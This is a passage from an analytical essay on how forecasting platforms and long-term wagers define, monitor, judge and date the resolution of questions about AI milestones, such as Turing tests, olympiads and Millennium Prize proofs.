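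People had noticed this gap earlier. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an AI agent that can use a computer, described the question as "resolved in spirit" since GPT-3 and Agent57 appeared in 2020, although those two systems fell far short of what the question's wording required.

The criteria can also be too easy to meet. Each of the four tests is short, so a system might pass them all and still be unable to do a job that takes weeks. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether the market's creator would count the first system to meet the criteria of Barnett's more demanding question as AGI. They gave a 76% chance that the creator wouldn't, although very few people had bet.

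This makes the forecasts hard to interpret even before the question resolves. One forecaster may have studied the limit on SAT exams, while another may be estimating when AI will seem generally intelligent. The community median may move a year earlier because forecasters expect faster progress or because more of them have stopped reading the criteria.

### Questions with no route to "no"

Suppose a yes/no question asks whether an AI will pass a certain test, and Metaculus will annul it if nobody runs the test. If developers would run the test only when sure of success, the question can realistically resolve Yes or be annulled, but not resolve No. Metaculus doesn't score annulled questions, so a forecaster who believes there is only a 30% chance of a pass still scores best by forecasting 99.9%, the highest probability Metaculus allows. Readers then can't learn the forecaster's actual estimate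 from the forecast.

Metaculus warns against questions like this because they reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. It also describes the opposite problem, in which the evidence needed for a Yes is so hard to obtain that No is the likely answer whether or not the event happens. The weakly general AI question partly has this problem. It has a valid answer if no system qualifies before 2200, but it would get the same answer if a system could have qualified in 2027 and nobody ever demonstrated it.

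### What Metaculus can do

If a source is "defunct, obsolete, or inadequate", Metaculus' administrators try to replace it with a functional equivalent, unless the criteria specify otherwise. This works well when several organizations measure the same fact. If one agency stops publishing a count of deaths from a disease, another agency's count may be almost as good. The Loebner Prize is harder to replace, because the administrators must first decide which features another contest would need to share, such as the 25 minutes, the expertise of the judges or the rule about fooling half of them.

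Administrators can also clarify an open question. For example, they told forecasters that judges with little knowledge of the subject would not satisfy the Loebner criterion. Someone who had reasonably expected ordinary people as judges would have forecast an earlier date, and the clarification made that forecast worse. Metaculus weights forecasts by how long they stood, so a clarification after six years can affect most of a forecaster's score, whereas one in the first week affects little of it. Metaculus therefore prefers to clarify early, and to add missing detail instead of changing the meaning. It also asks forecasters to report problems while a question is open, and demands stronger evidence from anyone who first complains after it has closed.

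As a last resort, administrators can resolve the question as Ambiguous or annul it. This discarded a month of predictions from the five people who had forecast on the Loebner Prize. For the weakly general AI question, it would discard the work of about 1,800 people over more than six years. The longer a question runs, the more work administrators discard by annulling it, and the more likely it is that some part of the criteria no longer works.

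### Rules or principles?

In *Systematizing Epistemics*, David Manheim compares this problem to accounting. American accounting relies on detailed rules that try to cover every case. When companies find a loophole, they exploit it until the authorities write another rule. International accounting relies more on a few principles, such as consistency and an accurate picture of a company's finances. Suppose a company ends its financial year on 18 December to leave out a large loss on 23 December. A rule-based system forbids this only if a rule fixes the end of the year, while a principle-based system treats it as a clear misrepresentation of the company's finances, even if nobody foresaw the trick.

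Rules and principles both require judgment. People use most of it when they write the rules, whereas with principles they use it when a case comes up. Manheim gives two reasons to prefer rules. They limit the power of people whom others don't trust, and they make decisions predictable. A driver can know in advance what a speed limit allows, but may disagree with a police officer about what counts as unsafe driving.

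Forecasters usually want rules for resolving a question, while the people who read the forecasts care more about the subject of the question. Manheim gives the example of a question meant to predict how many people would catch COVID-19 in early 2020. If it counted only confirmed cases, forecasters would largely be predicting how quickly governments could make and distribute tests. Manheim also argues that "the best published estimate" may be a better criterion than a figure from one named source, since the source may close or a better one may appear.

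The two Loebner questions are a small test of this argument. The one that depended on the prize itself was clear, but Metaculus had to abandon it after 33 days. The one that asked for a test of the same type has lasted more than six years. Its flexibility has left forecasters less certain about what will count, and led to the dispute over GPT-4.5.

Some forecasters object to resolving questions by judgment instead of fixed criteria. The Manifold question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* would resolve YES if industry experts agreed that an AI system had reached that milestone. One trader refused to bet because industry experts are biased. Another bet NO because Metaculus's detailed criteria for the same milestone require a unified system and include the game Montezuma's Revenge, even though the experts would decide the outcome. In the comments on Manheim's post, a critic said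 that an adaptive approach is hard to use beyond a small group of like-minded people, because wording that seems clear to one person may not seem clear to another. The critic had become much less comfortable using Polymarket, a betting site, after it appeared to change the criteria for a question on a US election.

In reply, Manheim conceded that there is no decisive case for letting principles override rules. As a compromise, he proposed that the intention behind a question should decide the result only when the wording is ambiguous.

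This compromise works fairly well for the Turing test. "Of the type" is ambiguous, and the purpose was to find a system that could withstand serious questioning. A five-minute chat with students is weak evidence of that, so Metaculus was right to ask for more. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) states these requirements explicitly and allows any test format, so it doesn't depend on a particular contest.

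The compromise helps less with Montezuma's Revenge. The game was presumably included to show that a system could learn an unfamiliar game about as quickly as a person. ARC-AGI-3 is arguably better evidence of that, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But the criteria clearly name Montezuma's Revenge and its 24 rooms, so a judge who accepted ARC-AGI-3 instead would be changing the question. That would take points from forecasters who read the criteria carefully and predicted a long wait because they expected nobody to bother with the game.

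The SAT clause is harder still. Its limit of ten exams was meant to stop a system from succeeding by memorizing answers, and using an exam written after the system's training would prevent that more convincingly. But the wording is clear, so even Manheim's compromise would not allow the substitution. If the author had stated the limit's purpose in the criteria and allowed any equally good safeguard against memorization, the judge could have accepted the new exam without overriding the rules.

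## Who watches the question and who decides it?

Even with good criteria, someone has to notice that an AI system may have crossed the threshold, and someone has to rule on whether it did. The first job requires a little attention at intervals for decades, while the ruling may be needed only once but calls for expertise and impartiality.

### Waiting for a report

Metaculus often relies on its users to notice when a question should be resolved. Every question lists a resolution date, but the date is often approximate. A user who thinks a ruling is overdue can write "@admins" in a comment, though Metaculus asks users to do this at most once a week per question. Manifold's *AI singularity props*, a collection of bets about AI, automates more of this process. A trader types a command and submits evidence, and an AI system compares it with current sources. Anyone who uses the command in bad faith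 is blocked for a week.

Between reports, this arrangement takes almost no work. It works well when many people follow a question. In 2026, Anthony's question about weakly general AI had 682 comments and Barnett's about general AI had 670, so someone would very likely notice a serious claim to have met either set of criteria. The IOI question had far fewer forecasters, and Manifold's traders were slow to notice the result that met its criteria.

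People also send reports only when something has happened. If a question has received none for a decade, the milestone may not have arrived, or everyone may have stopped following the question.

### Looking on fixed dates

The alternative is a review on a set date, such as every January. If a milestone arrives at a random point in the year, a yearly reviewer finds it six months late on average. Bosse and colleagues measured 13 minutes per question, and at that rate one person could check 100 open questions in about three working days a year.

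It is harder to make sure somebody still does it in the fortieth year. *A Library to Die For* (Hill, 2026) describes an art project in Oslo with the same problem. Writers hand over manuscripts that the city will keep secret until 2114, and the organizers hold a ceremony in the same forest every year. Their children and grandchildren take part. Unlike a date in a database, the ceremony regularly brings in people who could take over.

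A review only finds what is visible on the day of the search. If someone used an AI system to do something remarkable and told nobody, a yearly search and a system of reports will both miss it.

### Ten predictions after seven months

In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made ten predictions about what AI systems would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she chose an easier task that she thought was about 80% likely and a harder one that she thought was about 20% likely. In August, she reviewed all ten on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI assistants, Fable and Sol.

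| Area | Easier task | Status on 13 August | Harder task | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | Close, but not done | Make a film of over ten minutes that resembles a festival entry | Not done |
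| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt | Probably done | Make a text game or visual novel as good as acclaimed examples | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

Three of the ten predictions had no clear answer, even though the judge had written them herself and had only seven months of news to search.

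The assistants disagreed about whether an AI had already organized a child's birthday party. Fable thought one probably had, without anyone documenting it publicly, and Sol thought probably not. Cotra leaned toward Sol's view but called the question unclear, because every component seemed to exist and perhaps nobody had wanted to spend the necessary money and effort on a child's party. She was more confident that no AI had planned a wedding from start to finish, because she might well have been invited to the first one and was sure she would at least have heard about it.

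A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against an AI-planned wedding than against an AI-planned birthday party. Suppose a reviewer starts out 50% confident that each event has happened. If a search would find the wedding 95% of the time when there had been one, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5%. If it would find the party only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 44%. Searching again for the party in January adds little, because parents who didn't write about it in August are unlikely to have done so since.

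Other verdicts changed on closer inspection. Fable first thought that someone had met the easier video target, because several companies advertised products that seemed to meet it. When Cotra asked for specific examples, the assistants found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. For the visual novel, they pointed to games advertised by their makers as almost entirely AI-generated. Cotra suspected that most had needed more human work than writing a single paragraph, but she thought a good setup could probably meet her criteria. She was judging what AI could do, whereas a stricter judge might have waited until someone had done it.

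After AI agents resolved more than a dozen open questions, Cotra posted on X that her prediction about an AI-written mathematics paper had been beaten. Several people replied that an AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. She then called the prediction ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit".

The mathematics news also prompted her to check the other nine predictions. The one about Pokémon was still unresolved, although Claude Opus 4.7 had finished *Pokémon Red* in May and Fable had finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June.

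### Who should rule?

Once someone has noticed a possible success, the ruling can fall to several kinds of judge.

| Judge | Expertise | Conflict of interest | If the judge is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | Experienced with questions, not necessarily with AI | Usually small | Colleagues take over while the platform lasts |
| Resolution Council | Can suit the subject | Depends on who sits on it | Metaculus may choose a replacement |
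| Committee chosen by the author or the bettors | Can suit the subject | Members may favor whoever chose them | Depends on what the agreement provides |
| The AI's developer | Knows the system best | Severe | A successor company may not make the statement |
| Named individual | Depends on the person | May have a reputation at stake | The question may lose its only judge |

Platform staff handle the ordinary cases, and Metaculus can resolve a question again if it later finds that the ruling was wrong given the information available at the time. Rulings cause more trouble where real money is involved. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* describes resolution disputes as endemic on the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi.

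Metaculus sometimes appoints a Resolution Council for questions that it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. The council is one or more people, identified in the criteria, who choose the resolution that fits the question best. Their authority makes an Ambiguous ruling less likely, but forecasters then have to predict the council's judgment as well as the event.

The announcement *AI Forecasting Resolution Council* proposed a shared panel of volunteer AI researchers who would rule on difficult questions from any forecasting project. An organization called Parallel Forecast would manage the requests. The first members were to serve for about a year, so a question spanning decades would have needed many successive groups of members. Many of the people best able to judge an AI system also work for companies that build such systems, which can create a conflict of interest.

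Two people with opposing views can let a panel they both accept decide a question. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed to let judges decide whether AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, so their panel only has to last until then. Marcus, a well-known skeptic of generative AI, will give $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds, and Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, will give $20,000 if it fails.

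### Taking someone's word for it

A question about what a developer has said is easy to resolve. Metaculus' *Major AI lab claims to have created AGI in 2025* (2025) resolved No without anyone having to define AGI. But such a question measures what a company is willing to announce. A company may claim AGI early to impress investors, or avoid the term because it would attract regulators.

A question about whether a company has claimed AGI must define what counts as a claim. Greg Brockman's statement about AGI was a personal belief, so it is debatable whether OpenAI itself had claimed anything. Manifold's bet on whether the developer xAI will announce AGI deals with this by requiring an authorized representative to claim explicitly, in an official public statement, that xAI has achieved it.

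RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that AGI has been achieved* excludes company statements. A government has to make a formal declaration that uses the term "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence". A US official's announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI would count. This removes the company's conflict of interest but introduces the government's, since governments also like to announce that their country is ahead.

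The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament relied on one person's judgment to resolve a question about AGI. Forecasters gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that superforecasters gave median probabilities of 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%, while the five AI specialists who answered gave 9%, 46% and 87%.

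Bostrom was born in 1973, so he would be about 127 by the last of these dates. Forecasters who gave 75% were presumably expecting someone to stand in for him, or thinking about AGI and ignoring the judge. The choice of judge seems to matter at earlier dates too. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, although they had given Bostrom a 21% chance of affirming it by 2050. The survey defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labor or transform the world as profoundly. Forecasters may have expected Bostrom to accept much less. (More people answered the survey than the tournament question, and nobody had any incentive to answer it carefully, so the comparison is rough.)

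Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved YES if either of two AI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, acknowledged success. In the comments, traders examined the wording of an earlier statement by Yudkowsky and guessed what he would accept. Having two possible judges makes it more likely that at least one will be available, but it also makes YES more likely, because only the more lenient one has to be satisfied.

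Some people avoid judges by betting on a statistic. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), one side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The government publishes the figures on a schedule, so the bettors don't need a panel of experts or anyone to watch for news. However, an AI system might be able to do almost any job for years before the economy grew that fast, so the bet's outcome is weak evidence of when the capability arrived.

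### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

A committee will decide the best-known long bet on AI. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. It was the first wager on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

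Kapor thought people learned mainly from experience, much of which nobody writes down, so a machine that had learned from books would not fool a clever judge, though he could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT. Kurzweil expected faster computers and a better understanding of the brain to produce human-level intelligence well within thirty years.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure, which he prepared in consultation with Kapor. Three judges interview four candidates by text message: one computer and three people, called foils, whom the judges must not already know. Each judge spends two hours with each candidate, making 24 hours of interviews in all. The candidates may invent their life stories. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must:

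- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- get a median rank at least as high as those of two of the three foils.

If there are no ties, only two of the four candidates can satisfy the ranking condition, so even a perfect imitation of a person would pass no more than half the time. Each session includes at least three of these trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. Over three trials, a computer with a 50% chance in each has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one and a 12.5% chance of passing all three.

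A committee of three has to fill in such details. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send someone in their place, and those two members choose the third. If either man is unavailable and has named nobody, Long Now appoints the person who best represents the views in his 2002 essay. If the first two members can't agree on the third, Long Now chooses someone to represent a middle ground. Because two members are openly partisan, the third will probably decide any dispute.

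The bettors, or the committee if either bettor is unavailable, can change the rules only if the rules are inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. This resembles Manheim's compromise between rules and principles, but gives the bettors and committee more freedom, since they can correct wording that is clear but unfair. They may need to correct the rule that the test's judges and foils must be humans as people understood the term in 2001, with no enhancement from machine intelligence, including "the use of an external computer". A strict reading might exclude much of the population by 2029.

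The wager combines both kinds of monitoring. Kurzweil, another committee member or Long Now can call for a session at any time, though Kurzweil or the member would have to find the money for it. Long Now doesn't have to run more than two of these early sessions. A final session takes place in 2029, whether or not anyone has reported a likely winner. This removes one weakness of the question about weakly general AI, which could stay open because nobody runs the tests. But someone still has to supply a computer set up to imitate a person for two hours.

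The wager has no winner yet. In 2014 people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, but Kurzweil posted a transcript of a conversation with it and was unimpressed. He expected many more dubious claims before a real success, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations was much more convincing, but its interrogators had a small fraction of the time that the wager's judges will have. Ben Bergen, who helped run that experiment, now thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness instead of intelligence, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

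Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters about Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In October 2025, they gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% at one point. It resolves YES only if Long Now announces that Kurzweil has won.

The Turing test wager could be settled without a test. Under the rules of Long Bets, a bet is settled if both bettors are alive and agree on who won. Otherwise, Long Now decides. In 2017, for example, the investor Ted Seides conceded a bet against Warren Buffett before its term was over. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* thought a concession was the best chance of settling the Turing test wager, since nobody seemed to be planning any tests. Another replied that Long Now appeared committed to holding one in 2029.

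### When the judge is gone

If either bettor dies, Long Now can replace him. If the winning charity has closed and the winner has died, Long Now can choose another charity close to the winner's intention. But the wager's rules name nobody to replace Long Now.

Gwern considered this risk in 2017 in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. Long Now had existed for 21 years, its finances looked healthy, and nobody had complained about its rulings on the nine or so bets that had ended. But the betting site had seen almost no activity for a decade and had been practically unusable for several years, and Gwern recommended winding it down. Long Now was still publishing in October 2026 and only has to last three more years to settle this wager.

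Questions that run for decades may outlast their judges. Suppose each judge has a 2% chance each year of dying, retiring or losing interest. The chance that a judge appointed in 2026 is still available in 2060 is 0.98³⁴, or 50%. With three independent judges, the chance that at least one remains is 88%. After 180 years, roughly the horizon of the general AI questions, that chance falls to 8%. Appointing more judges at the start therefore helps for a few decades, but longer questions need a way to appoint new ones.

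Metaculus can replace an absent member of a Resolution Council, but resolving the question then depends on the platform surviving. If Metaculus also has a 2% risk of disappearing each year, it has a 50% chance of still existing in 2060 to appoint a replacement, however many judges it began with.

### Can AI systems do it?

An AI system can check thousands of questions without getting bored. For their January 2026 paper, Bosse and colleagues used FutureSearch's system to write 1,499 questions on subjects such as regulation, court cases and hurricanes. The questions all concerned events between mid-October and the end of December 2025, and the same system resolved them in the second half of January.

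It works in three steps:

1. Three AI agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro search the web separately and each propose a resolution. Two have identical instructions and the third has different ones.
2. If all three agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a fourth agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 investigates and breaks the tie.

The first three agents disagreed on 131 questions, about 9% of the total. The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled five. The expert who checked 100 of these by hand found four errors. One Yes should have been No, one No should have been Yes, and the system should have annulled the other two. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. That is a good result, since always answering No would have been wrong about 30% of the time.

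These questions had passed a strict selection, however. The system discarded about nine in ten of the original 14,073, keeping a question only if one AI agent judged that another could "very certainly" resolve it. A question about general AI that depends on a defunct contest and an unverifiable limit on training data would probably have failed. The sources were also only weeks old when the agents looked for them. After thirty years, many of the pages would have moved or disappeared.

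The agents were weakest at handling the problems that long-range questions are most likely to have. Three questions in the expert's sample needed to be annulled, which suggests about 45 in the full set, but the system annulled only five, all through Claude. Gemini tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. On a question about a US government web page, Claude sometimes looked up archived copies from the right dates, while Gemini relied on the current page and its "last updated" note.

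They also had trouble showing that something had not happened. A US attack on Greenland would have been widely reported, so finding no reports was good evidence that there hadn't been one. But to check whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, the agents needed a database they had difficulty searching, and the Gemini agents got the answer wrong. As with the sanctions list or Cotra's birthday party, a lack of reports is weaker evidence against an unpublicized AI capability than against an invasion.

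A question that stays open for decades also gives the system many chances to make a mistake. Each of the 1,499 questions needed one ruling after a fixed deadline, but a milestone that could arrive at any time needs repeated checks. One false Yes would close the question early. If each yearly check has a 1% chance of a false Yes, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 40 years is 33%. Using several copies of the same model helps less than it might seem, because the copies often make the same mistakes. An AI system might also have to rule on a milestone that its own developer claims to have reached.

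The risk is much smaller if the AI system only searches for apparent successes every year and sends each one, with its evidence, to a human judge to decide. For 100 open questions, a 1% false alarm rate would mean about one unnecessary referral a year, which would take the judge perhaps 15 minutes.

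## Which date counts once a threshold has been reached?

Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces, in 2002 and 2003. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution and announced the award in 2010, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. A forecaster who predicted in 2001 that a proof would come within five years would have been marked wrong if the question used the date of the award, even though the proof was posted in time.

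Backdating avoids this problem, because a slow and careful ruling then doesn't make the event look later than it was. But the judge still has to decide which earlier day to record.

### The default and the clause

By default, Metaculus backdates the answer to when the criteria were met. The criteria in Barnett's question about general AI are abilities, such as being able to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the system as a machine. A system meets that condition on the day it becomes able to pass, whether or not anyone has tested it, so the default would be to use that date.

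Barnett's question uses its own rule instead of the default. It resolves to the day on which a talk, paper, press release or other public report first described the qualifying system and what it can do, even if the judgment that it qualifies comes later. Suppose a laboratory finishes training a system in November 2030 and describes it in a paper on 1 March 2031. Outside testers show in June that it meets the criteria, and Metaculus rules in September. The answer is 1 March, because the June tests establish that the paper counts but don't change the date.

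Whichever of three things happens first settles the question. Someone can demonstrate a single system that meets all the criteria, or its developers can state confidently and credibly that an existing system can meet them. Otherwise, Barnett and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. The same clause sets the date in each case, so a vote held in 2035 could resolve the question to a date in 2031.

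The default can give the same result as the clause. OpenAI gave no date for its test of o3 on the programming Olympiad, and Metaculus recorded a day in the month of publication.

When the judge knows only the period in which something happened, Metaculus normally uses the midpoint. For instance, if January is the first month with unemployment below 4%, the answer is 15 January. This is harmless for a month, but a judge who used the midpoint of a two-year window as the date a capability was attained could be wrong by up to a year, and would be wrong by six months on average if every day in the window were equally likely.

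### When a recorded date turns out to be wrong

Metaculus can correct a ruling that was wrong given the information available at the time. Suppose it has recorded 1 March 2031 as the answer to Barnett's question, and someone then finds a recording of a public talk from October 2030 that described another qualifying system. The talk was available when Metaculus ruled, so Metaculus would have good reason to change the answer to October 2030.

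Suppose a former employee reveals in 2040 that a laboratory secretly had a qualifying system in 2028. Under Barnett's clause, the recorded date stands, because nobody had described that system in public. If the question had asked for the attainment date, the recorded answer would be false, even though Metaculus had ruled correctly on the evidence available to it. Metaculus would then have to decide whether to reopen a nine-year-old ruling based on one person's testimony.

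### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it with the company's AI system, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community independently verified it the next day, according to MathWorld.

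Few AI milestones will be this easy to date, since confirmation came only a day after disclosure. The attainment date is less certain, because Claude may have been able to do its part for some time before Alpöge used it for this.

Clay's ruling will take much longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* lists three conditions that a solution must satisfy before Clay will even consider it:

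- a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, has published it;
- at least two years have passed since publication;
- mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

Clay then decides whether the solution deserves detailed consideration. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area, and the committee must report within "a reasonable time", according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). If Clay rejects a solution and new information later emerges, it waits another two years before reconsidering.

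Even if a suitable journal had published the Riemann proof on the day of its release, Clay could not have awarded the prize before 20 November 2028. Perelman waited about seven years, under an earlier version of the rules. A similar wait would put the Riemann prize near the end of 2033.

Clay might also never award the prize. It gives the prize to people, and may decide against any award if it can't settle who deserves the credit, which could be difficult when an AI system did much of the work. Clay doesn't have to explain its decision and normally keeps its deliberations confidential for 50 years, so a forecasting site that relied on the prize might never learn whether Clay had doubts about the proof or only about who deserved the credit.

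The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". Clay acknowledged that formal verification was far less developed when it wrote the rules, but defended the "unhurried" process because acceptance should come from human understanding, which it expects to be hard to reach. The Lean check is therefore enough to resolve a forecasting question about whether the proof is correct, but not one about whether mathematicians understand it.

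### How the expert panel's question resolves

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts. One question was whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median forecast for the 2040 deadline was 60%. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

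The question resolves Yes only if there are "credible reports by CMI that a solution has been found" (CMI is the Clay Mathematics Institute). The solution must come from an AI, or from people who testify that AI gave them substantial help. Help is substantial if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI-assisted part is original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without the AI. If there are no credible reports, the question resolves No.

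The wording leaves open whether Clay's report has to arrive by the deadline or only the solution does. For the Riemann proof, the choice of date would give these answers:

| Date that must fall before the deadline | When it fell, or could fall | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainment: Claude could do its part | By 20 November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure: Alpöge released the proof | 20 November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
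| Confirmation: the Lean community verified it | 21 November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruling: Clay awards the prize | Late 2028 at the earliest | No | Uncertain | Probably yes |

The first three rows assume that Clay eventually reports a solution and that the five mathematicians find Claude's help substantial. In the last row, a yes for 2030 would require a journal to publish the proof by the end of 2028 and Clay to act almost as soon as its rules allow.

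However, a report needn't take the form of a prize, and Clay's December statement may already be enough. In it, Clay welcomed the announcement that a proof "had been found and formally verified". A strict judge could object that Clay welcomed the announcement without endorsing the proof, and that its website still listed the problem as "Active" in late November. The statement probably meets the criteria as written, but a judge who wanted Clay's formal verdict could reasonably wait.

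If Clay reported nothing further by the end of 2027, the first question would resolve No. If Clay then awarded the prize in 2033 for a proof from 2026, anyone who backdated the solution to 2026 would have to change the 2027 answer to Yes six years later, and probably the 2030 answer too.

On 8 September 2026, 73 days before the release of the Riemann proof, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. This earlier candidate doesn't change the answer to the panel's question, since both results came in 2026. A question asking for the exact day would resolve to 8 September, unless its judge relied on MathWorld, which listed the Riemann hypothesis as solved but Navier–Stokes only as having a "proposed solution".

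Other versions of the question require publication in a journal. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), an AI must solve a problem "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result. Because publication is part of the event, the answer can't be backdated to before the journal publishes. The question's range starts in 2030, and its 17 forecasters put 26.5% of their probability on earlier dates. A journal would have to take more than three years to publish the Riemann proof for the answer to fall within the range. The proof may not qualify anyway, because Alpöge worked on it with Claude. Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* also accepts an "officially accepted CMI submission" as evidence, but the Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't take submissions, so traders can only wait for a journal.

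### Does last year's exam count?

People making a wager can disagree about which date counts without noticing. In February 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the two possible judges of Manifold's Olympiad market, published predictions on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. According to Manifold, the AI had to exist before the contest in question and work under its time limits.

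Yudkowsky and Christiano based their terms on an existing challenge that required developers to release their system publicly before the contest began. Yudkowsky disliked this requirement because he thought such practical obstacles could produce a No even when the technical capability existed. He wanted to predict the capability itself, which suggests counting the date it was attained. Christiano, however, required the system to be built before the contest, which tied success to a particular exam.

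The difference began to matter in early 2025, when OpenAI had announced o3 and the next Olympiad was months away. One trader proposed testing o3-mini, a smaller model, on the 2024 problems. If OpenAI could confirm that the model hadn't seen them, the trader argued, a gold-level score would show that the capability existed, and nobody would need to wait until July. Another trader replied that o3-mini couldn't qualify because it was newer than the 2024 contest. A third pointed out that a model trained after an exam may have memorized the answers. Christiano settled the argument by saying that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest.

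Metaculus had accepted this kind of evidence for the programming Olympiad, where o3's score on the 2024 problems resolved the question. Both rules are defensible. A developer can test a system on problems from past contests on any day of the year, but outsiders have to trust the developer's account of the training data. A new contest removes most of that worry, but it comes once a year, so a system that becomes good enough in August has to wait eleven months.

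Traders also asked why the market ran until December if the contest was in July. One answer was that a company might build a winning system before the contest and announce it afterward. Such a system would still count if it passed the July exam and Christiano or Yudkowsky accepted that its training data contained none of the problems.

### Capabilities that nobody has announced

OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes shows how hard it is for outsiders to date a capability. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that the company used 10,000 AI agents running on a model that the public couldn't use. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that OpenAI deployed the agents on 28 August and that they took 88 hours, so they would have finished by about 1 September. But OpenAI said its effort began on 1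 September, which would put the proof around 5 September.

A few days hardly matter on a question that runs for decades. But both accounts give only the date of the proof. The model may have been able to find the proof as soon as OpenAI finished training it, and an earlier version might have managed it too. Only OpenAI could test this, by giving the same task to each earlier version.

Sometimes even the developer doesn't know that a model has reached the threshold. GPT-4.5 did much better in Jones and Bergen's Turing test when it was told to play a character. If nobody had tried this until 2027, the 2025 model would not have passed until then, but a question that uses the attainment date would still resolve to 2025.

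Barnett's clause gives a less obvious result. Suppose a company describes a model in 2027, and in 2029 engineers find a way to make it meet all the criteria. If they added memory or robot-control software, they arguably made a new system, and the answer is 2029. If they only changed the prompt, the software is the same as in 2027. But the clause requires a public description of the system "and its capabilities", and the 2027 description didn't include the ones needed to meet the criteria.

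The later date is the better reading, although a reader could argue that any general account of the model's abilities was enough. Using the earlier date would make the answer depend on how long people keep experimenting with old models. If someone found in 2035 that a model from 2026 would also have qualified, the answer would have to change again.

### Criteria met one at a time

Barnett's question has four requirements. The system must pass the Turing test and, when connected to suitable robotic hardware, assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields, with no field below 75%, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first attempt.

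Barnett's question, like Anthony's, requires a single unified system. If four different systems meet one requirement each, the last of them in 2031, the question stays open. If a single system that meets all four is then publicly described in 2033, the answer is 2033, even though separate systems had met every requirement two years earlier.

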